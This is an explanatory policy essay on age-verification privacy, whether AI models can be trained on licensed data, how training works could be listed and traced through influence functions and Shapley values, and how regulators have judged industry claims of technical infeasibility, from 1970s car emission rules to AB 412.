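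A blind signature disguises the serial number. In one version, the company keeps a number d secret and publishes two others, e and n, chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number. All calculations use remainders after division by n. The phone multiplies the serial number m by r^e, where r is random, and sends the result to the company. The company raises it to the power d, which gives m^d × r, and sends that back. The phone divides by r to get m^d, which is the company's signature on a number it never saw. The site raises this signature to the power e and gets m, which shows that only the company could have signed it.

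Tokens don't remove every risk. The checking company still sees the passport and has to delete its copy. If someone collects a token at 9.04 and uses it at 9.05, companies that share their logs might guess that the same person did both, so a phone should collect several tokens in advance. An adult can also give tokens to a younger brother, and nobody can trace them to the adult because they are anonymous. Sites can limit this by accepting each token only once, and phones can require a fingerprint before releasing one.

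The same tension affects face scans. A company that deletes every scan immediately protects its users' privacy, but unless it keeps some record of failed attempts, it can't stop a child from trying ten times. For existing users, a counter on the account would be enough, without keeping the picture. Someone who returns with a new account is harder to recognise.

Inference spares most adults a passport check or a face scan, but it requires the platform to analyse everyone's behaviour. Whether that is more private depends on what people object to. Someone who distrusts Meta with a passport may accept software that examines posts Meta already holds, while someone else may object more to a company guessing things about them without asking. Reddit argues in a case before Australia's High Court that the ban raises problems of privacy and political expression. The court began hearing the case on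 3 November 2026.

The Australian trial found that vendors generally handled data securely, but a summary of the *Age Assurance Technology Trial* also lists unnecessary data retention among its findings. Supporters can fairly reply that this is a fault in some vendors' behaviour, which the law can forbid. EFA's scepticism is still reasonable, because a privacy-preserving design protects only the users of companies that adopt it. A government that wants both age checks and privacy would have to require the companies that do the checking to delete the data, and inspect them as it inspects the platforms.

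## Listing training works and tracing outputs back to them

Authors and artists want AI developers to record whose work went into a model. Developers and their allies have answered that nobody can train a leading model without unlicensed copyrighted works, that developers can't list the works they used, and that nobody can tell which works shaped an output. These claims are independent, though people often treat them as one. A developer could have a complete list and still be unable to trace an output to anything on it. It could also license every work it used and fail to keep a list.

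### Whether leading models need unlicensed works

In a statement reported in January 2024, OpenAI told a House of Lords inquiry that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it's 'impossible' to create ChatGPT without copyrighted content*. The company reasoned that copyright covers almost every kind of human expression, including blog posts, forum posts, scraps of code and government documents.

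Read literally, the claim is close to true by definition, because "copyrighted" works include those licensed for anyone to reuse, such as Wikipedia's articles. Authors object to developers using works without permission, so what matters to them is whether a developer can build a leading model using only works that are out of copyright, openly licensed or paid for. The word "today's" also limits the claim to models that existed when it was made.

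In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models perform when trained on text that is free to use. They collected 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, software code and Wikipedia. They accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share the text for any purpose, which ruled out "non-commercial" licences. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on this text and compared them with models of similar size trained on unlicensed text.

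| Model | Permitted text only? | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | Exam knowledge (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | Yes | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 1 7B | No | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | Yes | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
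| DeepSeekLLM | No | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

The Comma models perform about as well as other models with equal training budgets, except on tests of everyday common sense, where they are clearly weaker. One such test is HellaSwag, which asks how an ordinary situation is likely to continue. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sports, and the Common Pile has little of these. OpenAI had put blog posts first in its list, so it was at least partly right about what a developer would miss.

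Even the better Comma model scores about 14 points below Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are further ahead. But Qwen3 had at least 18 times as much training, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the gap comes from licensing. In a smaller experiment that better isolates the effect of the data, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on the Comma text averaged 40.8, compared with 43.7 for FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, and 37.6 for the best earlier collection that aimed to be openly licensed. At that scale, avoiding unlicensed text lowered the average score by about 3 points.

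The stronger argument for OpenAI is that there is too little free text. After filtering, the Common Pile holds 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens at the 4 bytes per token that the Comma training figures imply. Training the larger Comma model already involved repeating some sources up to 16 times. Matching the 13 trillion tokens reportedly used for GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT when OpenAI wrote to the Lords, would take about 28 passes through the whole collection, and repetition on that scale improves a model less and less. The supply is growing, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, but far too slowly to close that gap soon.

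### Old books, newer datasets and paid licences

OpenAI added that training only on public-domain books and drawings from more than a century ago "might yield an interesting experiment". Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) have since run a similar experiment, described in *Introducing talkie*. They trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and an otherwise identical model on modern web pages with the same amount of computation. The old-text model did worse on average, though removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were about equally good at basic language understanding and arithmetic. Given examples of Python programs, the old-text model managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples.

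Some of the model's weakness comes from bad scanning. In a separate test, models trained on machine-read old texts learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple clean-up raised this to 70 per cent. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens of historical text, and predict that this would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The chat version of their present model learned partly from Anthropic's Claude, so only the version without chat training is a fair test of old text. OpenAI's phrase fits the result well, but a developer who avoids unlicensed works can still use some text from after 1930.

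Newer datasets haven't changed the situation much. *MixtureVitae* (2025) presents a 211-billion-token dataset that produces better models than other permissively licensed datasets, with a lead that widens as the models grow. The dataset also includes text that has no express licence but that its makers consider low-risk, so its scores don't show how well models trained only on licensed text would perform. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the Common Pile. TinyComma beats other open models of its size on the tests reported, but falls short of the larger Comma models.

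The Dutch project GPT-NL tried paying for part of its training data. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes the free part. The project also licensed other content, including the archives of most major Dutch newspapers. Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) compares the model's poor first results with those of Apertus, a Swiss model trained on ordinary web pages, except those whose owners opted out. The smaller Apertus model scored higher than GPT-NL on all four Dutch tests, and GPT-NL barely beat random guessing on factual knowledge.

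Open Future, a policy organisation that wants a levy on AI revenue instead of individual licences, acknowledges that the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Apertus was trained on more data, with a different mix, and GPT-NL's scores date from before its final stage of training. GPT-NL's developers also excluded more data than they had to, leaving out Wikipedia because they feared that its licence might oblige them to release the model openly. Open Future thinks this fear was almost certainly mistaken. Fewer than 55 billion of GPT-NL's training tokens were Dutch. The result is a reason for caution about small licensed datasets, but it doesn't show what OpenAI could build with a large licensing budget.

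Two American court cases help explain why the largest companies didn't take that route. Meta tried to negotiate with book publishers, found licensing harder than it had expected, and turned to pirate libraries with its chief executive's approval, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). In the other case, the judge wrote that Anthropic could have bought books from many places but preferred to steal them to avoid what its chief executive called a "legal/practice/business slog". In 2024 Anthropic began buying millions of printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. The word "slog" suggests that acquiring books legally was difficult rather than impossible, and the later purchases show that the company could afford at least the paper copies.

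Buying a book isn't the same as licensing it for training, and licensing everything would cost far more. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the writers of training data even a low wage would cost billions of dollars. The claim that it was "impossible" to build the leading models of early 2024 on permitted text is therefore defensible if developers could use only free text, but unproven if they could also pay for text. The decisive test would be to train a model at full scale on permitted text and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained without that restriction, but nobody has published such a test.

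The British government studied the question for more than a year without resolving it. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which followed a consultation that drew 11,520 responses, called the evidence on how copyright affects AI development in Britain "limited and uncertain". Ministers had favoured letting developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out. Most respondents rejected that, and many in the creative industries made an infeasibility claim of their own, arguing that an opt-out would be impractical. Apertus shows that a developer can remove opted-out pages from a web crawl, even pages collected before the owner objected, but not that a painter can find every site that has copied her pictures and opt out on each one. The government dropped the plan as its preferred option and promised more research.

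### What AB 412 asked developers to list

California's AB 412, a bill by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have let copyright owners find out whether a developer had trained on their works. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called it "practically impossible to comply with". EFF understood the bill to require a list of every registered work in the training data, and pointed out that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against. The public can't inspect some registered works at all, because a software company can register code while keeping it secret. Ownership is often just as hard to determine. A forum user may post a poem without saying who wrote it, and a website may show three pictures, one registered, one openly licensed and one out of copyright.

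These are sound objections to a duty to identify every registered work unprompted. A developer with billions of web pages would have to find out the legal status of each, and for many pages no record of it exists.

Bauer-Kahan changed the bill more than once in response to such concerns. The Daily Journal reported that a 2025 amendment required developers to make only a "reasonable effort" to identify works. In 2026 she accepted changes that removed what she called "prescriptive technical language", according to a CalMatters transcript. Under the 11 June 2026 version, a developer must provide a way to submit requests through its website, but it doesn't have to search for a work until the owner asks. The owner must prove their identity and supply the registration numbers of their works. The developer then has 30 days to search its training datasets and other records and tell the owner which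 of those works it found.

That order of events removes most of EFF's difficulty. The developer no longer has to search a registry, because the owner provides the number. It also doesn't have to guess who owns an anonymous poem, because anyone making a request about the poem must show that they own it. EFF and a long list of industry associations still opposed the bill. Their coalition told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the requirements were "not feasible as a practical matter".

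Whether the search is feasible depends on the kind of match. Developers already compare documents on a large scale to remove duplicates. Kandpal and colleagues did this for the whole Common Pile, which has hundreds of millions of documents. They cut each text into overlapping runs of 20 tokens and treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90 per cent of the runs. A story of 1,000 tokens contains 981 such runs. Changing one word in the middle alters 20 of them, so 98 per cent still match, and about five scattered changes would bring the match below 90 per cent. To find a chapter inside a larger file, a developer would instead measure how much of the chapter the file contains, using the same index.

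A paraphrase shares almost no runs of text with the original. The bill called for a search that finds "substantially similar" copies, which no program can do reliably if the phrase has its usual meaning in copyright law. But programs can handle the bill's examples, such as cropping, resizing, excerpts and changes of file format. If a court read the duty as covering only such changes, developers could probably comply.

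Two practical problems would have remained. A registration number doesn't contain the work, so a developer would also need some of the work's content to search for. The bill let developers ask for other information they reasonably needed, but not for a copy good enough to train on. A photographer could send a small version of her picture, but the owner of secret code would have to reveal some of it. The bill also set no acceptable rate of missed matches. Opponents feared that a developer would owe $1,000 for every omission from its list, with each day of delay after the deadline counting as a new violation. Bauer-Kahan agreed to give developers 30 days to correct a failure before an owner could sue, but a stated detection rate would have answered the objection more directly.

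EFF also worried about hobbyists who modify someone else's model and have never seen its training data. In the June version, the search covered records that the developer itself maintained, so a hobbyist would presumably search only what they had added. Models trained entirely on datasets free to the public, such as Comma, were exempt.

A committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026). The entry gives no reason, so it is unclear whether the feasibility argument affected the decision.

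### Information that never existed and information nobody kept

A developer who says "we can't list the works" can mean one of three things. The first is that the information never existed. If an anonymous poem has no name or licence attached, a developer can't identify its owner by searching harder. Even when a work has a licence, it may be wrong, because people often repost other people's work under licences they have no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues excluded several datasets for this reason and checked the 1,000 largest openly licensed web domains by hand, but they still warn that some mislabelled works may have got through.

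In other cases, someone had the information but didn't keep it. A program that downloads a web page has to know its address, which takes very little space to store beside the text. Common Corpus, a collection about as large as the Common Pile, doesn't retain full licensing information for each document across all its sources. A company that trains on a collection like this may truthfully say it doesn't know which licence covered a given page, but only because someone who handled the data earlier discarded that information. AB 412 would have done little about this. It would have required developers to keep the requests they received, but the June version contained no express duty to keep the datasets, so a developer that deleted its data would have had less to search.

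Companies also have information that they don't publish. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites and kept them, including copies it never used for training. When authors sued, it settled for $1.5 billion. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reports an expected payment of about $3,000 per author, which implies roughly 500,000 payments before legal fees. Because the settlement pays for particular books, the parties had to list which titles among the seven million files qualified.

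Books are the easiest works to list because they have titles, authors and catalogue numbers. The settlement also concerned what Anthropic had downloaded, which isn't the same as what it trained on. It is still strong evidence against a general claim that developers can't list works, but weak evidence about whether they can list forum posts.

The EU's AI Act requires less detail. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content on an official template. The summary can describe collections and websites without naming every work, so developers can complete it even if ownership records are missing. But a novelist can't learn from it whether her book was in the data. California's AB 2013 has the same limitation, and the Senate Judiciary Committee observes that an artist must still file a lawsuit to find out. In Britain, most respondents to the government's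 consultation wanted developers to disclose their sources, while technology companies wanted any commitments to be high-level and industry-led. The government agreed that more transparency would help copyright owners. For now, it proposed to develop best practice with industry and watch how other countries' rules worked out, rather than impose a duty.

### Estimating what a work contributed

Many open licences require users to credit the writer. Kandpal and colleagues note that giving credit is fairly simple when redistributing a dataset, but that tracing a model's predictions back to the training data that influenced them is still an active area of research.

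Tracing means answering a question about something that didn't happen: would the model have given a different answer if it had never seen this work? The surest way to find out is to remove the work, train again and compare. Influence functions estimate the result without training again. Let L be the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a text a low probability. If the developer removes one training document z from a set of n documents, the predicted change in the loss on an output q is

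(1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z), the gradient for the training document, lists how the loss on that document would change if each parameter increased slightly. It describes how the document was pulling on the model.
- H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves as the parameters change together. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the loss of that pull into the distance the parameters would move.
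- ∇L(q) is the same kind of gradient for the output. The raised T means that the calculation multiplies matching entries and adds them up, which gives the effect of the movement on the output.

If the answer is positive, the output would be less likely without the document, and if it is negative, the output would be more likely.

A model with a single parameter shows the method and its error. Suppose the model learns the average of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5, and the loss for each number is half its squared distance from the parameter. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 9 would move the parameter by −4/3, to about 3.7. The true average without the 9 is 3. The estimate is off because the 9 is a third of the data. With 1,000 numbers, the predicted change from removing one would be off by 0.1 per cent.

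The formula is harder to apply to language models. It assumes that training ended at the lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. The Hessian is also too large to store, let alone invert, because it has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model of Comma's size, with 7 billion parameters, that is 49 billion billion entries, or about 100 million terabytes at two bytes each.

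Researchers therefore approximate it. They can ignore interactions between the model's layers and replace each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, this reduces about 280 trillion entries to 34 million. The method still needs a gradient for every training document, which means running the model over the whole training set again. A developer can shorten the work by using a text search to select likely documents, but will then miss any document that influenced the answer without resembling it.

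### Checking the estimates by retraining

An estimate that relies on so many shortcuts needs to be tested. Removing a single document and retraining is a poor test for a large model, because the random order of the documents can change the model more than the removal does. Removing many documents at once gives a clearer signal. Researchers might train 100 small models, each on a different random half of the data, and record how well each predicts a chosen output. They then add up the influence scores of the documents in each half and check whether the totals rank the 100 models in the right order. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 would mean that the scores were useless.

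Training a leading model 100 times for such a test is infeasible, so the best evidence comes from small models. A company can truthfully say that nobody has checked influence scores for its largest model in this way. But it can't conclude that no answer is possible at any level of detail, because retraining a model without a whole source works well for measuring that source's influence. Kandpal and colleagues removed one of their 30 sources, a collection of practice tasks, and retrained their 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its average score fell from 40.8 to 40.0, with the largest drop on HellaSwag, from 39.9 to 37.6. Training computation is usually estimated as proportional to parameters times tokens, and by that rule each of these runs took about a 150th of the computation used to train the smaller Comma model. A developer could do many such runs, though the results might not carry over exactly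 to a larger model.

### Matching word for word

A method that needs less computation searches the training data for the words of the model's answer, without analyzing the model itself. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this across trillions of tokens for models whose training data is public. The search uses an index that sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts its entries. Finding a phrase in a trillion tokens then takes about 40 steps, because each step halves the part left to search. OLMoTrace looks for the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data and shows the documents that contain them.

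A match between a chatbot's answer and a training document shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the document caused the answer. If a chatbot writes that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell, a search may find the phrase in a textbook, a quiz site and an advertisement. Deleting the textbook and retraining the model probably wouldn't change the answer, because the phrase appears in many other places. A search can also miss a document that did shape the answer, since a model may learn an argument from one essay and reproduce it in different wording.

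Long, unusual matches are much stronger evidence. Even if a model that had never seen a novel could guess each next token half the time, a generous assumption, its chance of reproducing 50 tokens in a row would be less than one in 10¹⁴. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) treats the extraction of verbatim or nearly verbatim text as evidence that a model has memorised a work from its training data. Even then, the text alone may not show whether the model learned it from the publisher's edition, a pirate copy or a long quotation in a review.

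Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work without much trouble. They consider that result unsatisfying as policy, and Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the cases. If they are right, a court could decide whether a model contains a novel by trying to extract it, without using influence scores.

### Three identical copies

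Some difficulties with tracing would remain even with unlimited computing power. Suppose that three web pages carry the same poem, and that a model can learn to recite it from a single copy. If each page is scored by the effect of removing it alone, all three score zero, because the other two copies are enough. Yet removing all three would stop the model from reciting the poem. Influence functions can fail in a similar way, because a model that already predicts the poem almost perfectly has a gradient close to zero for every copy.

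The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, deals with this by averaging each page's credit over every order in which the pages could be added. The first page added makes the recital possible and gets all the credit, and the other two contribute nothing. Each page comes first in two of the six possible orders, so its average credit is 2/6, or a third, and the three shares now add up to one.

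Exact Shapley values take far too much computation for real training data because they depend on how the model would turn out if trained on every possible combination of pages. Even the 30 sources of the Common Pile have 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations, each of which would need its own trained model. Researchers can get an approximate answer by sampling some of the orders in which the data could be added.

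Splitting the credit equally also gives people a reason to cheat. If a model learns the same fact from two encyclopaedias, each gets half the credit. If one publisher then posts a second copy of its article, its share rises to two thirds, because it now has two of the three pages containing the fact. To prevent this, a developer would have to group all copies of a work before dividing the credit, using the same kind of search for near-duplicates that AB 412 called for. Tracing outputs fairly therefore requires at least a rough list of works.

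A company would be right to say that calculating exactly how much each training work contributed to each answer of a leading model is infeasible at present. This is a strong objection to a law that would base payments on those contributions, but creators can be paid without calculating them. GPT-NL has promised the owners of its licensed content half of its net licence revenue, to be divided by a formula. Open Future proposes a levy on the revenue of all commercial models trained on public information, with some of the money going to libraries, archives and other institutions that a copyright search would not identify. Both schemes require a decision about who gets how much, which people can negotiate without tracing individual outputs to training works.

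## Why companies' claims are hard to judge from outside

When a company says a requirement is technically infeasible, outsiders have to decide how far to believe it, even though the company knows more than they do and would gain from being believed. A novelist can't easily check a developer's claim that it can't list the books it trained on, because any records are on the developer's own computers. Californian legislators had the same problem in June 2024, when trade groups told them that platforms couldn't watermark text. OpenAI had already built a text watermark but hadn't released it.

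### How much a claim is worth

Suppose a legislator thinks a safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of being feasible. Suppose also that the company that would have to pay for it calls 95 per cent of infeasible safeguards infeasible, but also 70 per cent of feasible ones. Across 100 safeguards of each kind, the company would make 95 true claims and 70 false ones. Since 95 of the 165 claims are true, hearing one should raise the legislator's estimate of the chance that the safeguard is infeasible from 50 per cent to only about 58 per cent.

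If penalties or audits cut the 70 per cent to 20, the claim would be true in 95 cases out of 115, or about 83 per cent. The company's engineers would know no more than before, but the claim would be better evidence because the company would seldom make it about a safeguard it could build.

On the original figures, the legislator learns more when a company doesn't object than when it does. A company would fail to object in 5 of the infeasible cases and 30 of the feasible ones, so the probability of infeasibility falls to 5 in 35, or 14 per cent. Three companies objecting independently would raise the probability to 71 per cent, but three that signed the same letter may provide little more evidence than one.

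These percentages are illustrative, and the 70 per cent need not all be lies. If engineers sincerely believed 30 of the 70 false claims, a penalty for lying might remove only the other 40. Of the 125 claims left, 95 would be true, or 76 per cent.

### Honest mistakes

Engineers sometimes judge feasibility by a stricter standard than the law sets. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 let carmakers apply for a one-year delay if they could show that the technology to meet its new emission limits was not "available". Several applied in 1972 and argued that the word covered only technology that already existed. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this reading in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), noting that the companies' own engineers had admitted they could keep improving a design during the two years before production. Similarly, an engineer who says that a watermark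 doesn't work may be thinking of a skilled attacker when a bill only requires the mark to survive copying and pasting.

Companies also have little reason to look for the cheapest solution before a rule is final. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) points out that a firm may simply quote the price of equipment already on sale. It also cites an estimate that a limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, would force the destruction of at least 17,000 cattle. Once the limit was official, farmers found ways to adapt, and only three cows had to be destroyed.

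A trade association's claims are even harder to judge, because they have to suit its least able member. In 1972 Ford was ahead of General Motors (GM), which had mainly tested a less effective type of catalyst. A statement that "the industry can't do this" could have been true of GM but hidden how close Ford was to doing it. Similarly, an association that represents both large AI developers and small companies building on their models may say that "platforms" can't do something when only the small companies can't.

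Regulators make the opposite mistake when they underestimate the problems of putting a technology into ordinary use. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused the carmakers' applications in May 1972, although no car had yet been driven the 50,000 miles over which it had to meet the limits. The agency predicted emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor". For hydrocarbons from Fords it used 0.80, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study feasibility, used 2.5. The limit was 0.41 grams per mile, so a car that emitted 0.30 at 4,000 miles would pass at 50,000 miles by the EPA's factor, with 0.24, and fail by the Academy's, with 0.75.

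The EPA also assumed that owners would maintain their cars as carefully as the test required. For GM, it took emissions from cars with no converter and calculated how much of them a converter tested mainly on Fords would remove. An official extrapolates in the same way by assuming that a watermark that works in a laboratory will work equally well in every company's product.

### What the carmakers said and what they achieved

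Carmakers had already revised one claim of infeasibility when a rival product appeared. In March 1964 they told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year, according to Dexter's *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation. In June the state certified four devices as practical and reasonably priced, three of them catalytic converters from outside suppliers. Two months later the carmakers announced that they could supply their own devices for the 1966 models. They met the standard without converters, mainly by adjusting the engine.

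In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls. The case ended in a consent decree. When Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, it had reason to distrust the industry but no independent knowledge of what carmakers could build.

The Act was technology-forcing, meaning it set a standard no product yet met and a deadline for meeting it. Emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars had to fall by at least 90 per cent from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year. A stricter limit on nitrogen oxides was due a year later. At the 1972 hearings carmakers said the technology wasn't available for mass production, but several converter manufacturers disagreed. One of them, Engelhard, had tested a converter that met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles. Ford replied that the test had used lead-free petrol and a special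 oil that drivers wouldn't be able to buy in 1975. Both companies had an interest in the answer, and their statements could both be true.

Only one of the 500 test cars in the hearing record had met the 1975 limits. The Academy concluded that the technology was not available "at this time", but thought the larger manufacturers might still succeed if low-lead fuel was on sale and owners could replace their converters.

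The D.C. Circuit divided the burden of proof according to what each side knew. The carmakers had to produce the test results they held, and the EPA then had to show that its own method of prediction was reliable. The court distinguished "between prediction and prophecy" and found that the EPA had left too many assumptions unexplained.

The judges also considered which mistake would be worse. An EPA official had argued that the agency could correct a wrongly refused delay by relaxing the limits later, but probably couldn't take back a delay it had wrongly granted. The court thought wrongly refusing a delay would be worse, because if the EPA relaxed the limits at the last moment, a company that had already prepared to meet them would be selling cars that performed worse than its rivals'. The Academy had also estimated that one year's delay would add little pollution. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed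 with the result but doubted that judges could assess the engineering, and would have concentrated on whether opponents had been able to challenge the EPA's method.

The court sent the decision back to the EPA, and weaker interim limits applied to the 1975 models. Most of those cars had catalytic converters, which no mass-produced car had had before. In 1977 Congress delayed the original hydrocarbon limit to the 1980 model year and the carbon monoxide limit to 1983, and set a slightly weaker nitrogen oxide limit for 1981, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* by MECA, the trade association of companies that make emission controls.

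The evidence available in 1973 gave good support to the carmakers' claim that they couldn't sell a full range of cars meeting the original limits in 1975. Later events undermined their wider scepticism. Early in 1975 a GM vice-president called the three-way converter, which also removes nitrogen oxides, "a theoretical possibility". In 1976 a Volvo fitted with one was certified as meeting the limits originally set for that year, including the one for nitrogen oxides. GM and Ford introduced similar systems in limited production in 1977. Dexter suggests that without foreign competitors, nobody might have shown that the system could be mass-produced, and Congress might have weakened the standards. The Volvo's engine had only four cylinders, though, and in September 1978 manufacturers were still trying to adapt the system to the larger engines common in American cars.

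International Harvester's own claim held up better. The company said it couldn't make its light trucks comply because hauling heavy loads takes more engine power and produces hotter exhaust. The EPA didn't dispute this, but argued that the law allowed such trucks to disappear from the market as long as other companies met the basic demand for new cars. The court ruled that the strict limits applied only to passenger cars.

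### Predicted and actual costs

Studies of many rules are a better guide than one famous case, although they mostly measure cost rather than feasibility. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares regulators' forecasts for 28 environmental and workplace rules with what compliance later cost. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. Because the forecasts came from regulators, the comparison is not a direct test of companies' claims.

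*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011), an EPA working paper, summarises other comparisons. The US Office of Management and Budget found a more even split, though part of its sample came from the study by Harrington and colleagues. Hart Hodges looked at industry's forecasts and found all 12 too high, 11 of them by a factor of more than two.

| Study | Whose forecasts | Rules | Too high | Too low | Accurate or undetermined |
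|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | Regulators | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | Regulators | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Hodges, 1997 | Industry | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Hodges's result is striking but probably less clear-cut than it looks. Harrington and colleagues object that he sometimes compared an early forecast with a later one instead of with the actual cost. Outside events can also make a forecast look worse than it was. Early industry estimates put the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the time of the 1999 working paper, permits to emit a ton were selling for about $150. Part of the saving came from new techniques, but railway deregulation had also made low-sulphur coal easier to bring in.

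A forecast of total cost can be too high because the rule achieved less than planned. The 1999 working paper, which covers 25 rules, separates total cost from the cost of each unit of pollution removed. For rules from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), forecasts of unit cost were too high six times, too low six times and accurate seven times. OSHA's coke oven rule cost far less than predicted, largely because many companies didn't fully comply.

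Simpson questions whether regulators' forecasts are biased. Suppose a regulator predicts a cost of 100, and the true cost is equally likely to be 50 or 150. The prediction is right on average, but the ratio of predicted to actual cost is 2 in one case and 0.67 in the other. The average ratio is therefore 1.33, which looks like exaggeration. He tested forecasts for 18 rules with a method that avoids this problem, and couldn't reject the hypothesis that they were unbiased. The forecasts were still poor, ranging from about a fifth of the later figure to 11 times as much.

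Forecasters often fail to predict how companies will comply with a rule. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules. For nearly 70 per cent of the rules, firms complied in ways that differed substantially from what the agency had expected. A company that correctly says it can't meet a rule by the obvious method may therefore still be able to meet it another way.

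These studies cannot include rules that regulators abandoned after being told the rules were infeasible. Some of those rules might have been easy to meet and others disastrous. Also, if protests postpone a rule for two years and compliance then proves cheap, the warning may still have been accurate when the companies gave it, because they used the two years to find a better method.

### Mandates that outran the technology

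In 1978 OSHA set a limit on workers' exposure to lead, expecting smelters to adopt cleaner processes that were then in development. Only one US smelter used one of these processes, and it went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. Another process was still "on the horizon" in 1995. Companies relied on respirators and hygiene instead, which protected workers, but exposure levels were still above the limit in 1994. The rule cost less than OSHA had predicted, so the cost study counts OSHA's prediction as an overestimate.

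California's 1990 quota for zero-emission vehicles required the largest carmakers to make 2 per cent of the cars they offered in the state emission-free from 1998, rising to 5 per cent in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2003. In practice this meant battery cars, and the batteries of the time were heavy and expensive and gave a short range. The state's Air Resources Board consulted a panel of battery experts, which reported in late 1995 that advanced batteries wouldn't be ready in time. In March 1996 the board dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002, and it later weakened the one for 2003.

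The carmakers were right about the 1998 quota, but they would have been wrong to say that battery cars could never sell in large numbers. About a fifth of the new cars registered in California in 2023 were fully electric. The quota was about two decades early, far longer than any delay the board could have granted as a routine adjustment.

In 2007 Congress required fuel companies to use rising amounts of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from the woody parts of plants. The law set the 2012 requirement at 500 million gallons but directed the EPA to lower each year's figure to the amount it expected producers to supply. The EPA cut the 2012 figure to less than 9 million gallons. Even that was optimistic, since the EPA had predicted several million gallons for both 2010 and 2011, and producers had supplied none that qualified. Refiners had to buy credits from the government to make up for the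 missing fuel.

In January 2013, in *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit struck down the 2012 figure. The EPA had deliberately skewed its forecast upward to encourage investment, and the court held that the law required a neutral forecast. As in the car case forty years earlier, the agency lost because its prediction of what industry could do was not reliable enough.

### Which mandates succeeded

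The car standards came closer to success partly because catalysts already worked elsewhere. Manufacturers sold them for mining machinery in the 1950s, so the remaining problems were mainly durability, fuel and fitting them to cars. Battery cars and cellulosic fuel, by contrast, needed large improvements in their most basic component or process. Companies can also succeed without an existing product to adapt. In 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, a coolant that doesn't damage the ozone layer, but about five years later carmakers were using it in most new American car air conditioners.

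It also matters how much control the regulated company has over compliance. Carmakers could redesign their engines and buy converters from eager suppliers. Refiners could buy cellulosic fuel only if someone else learned to make it, and fining refiners did little to solve the producers' technical problems. A car with a converter was still an ordinary car to its driver, but carmakers could meet a quota for battery cars only if enough customers accepted a shorter range or a higher price.

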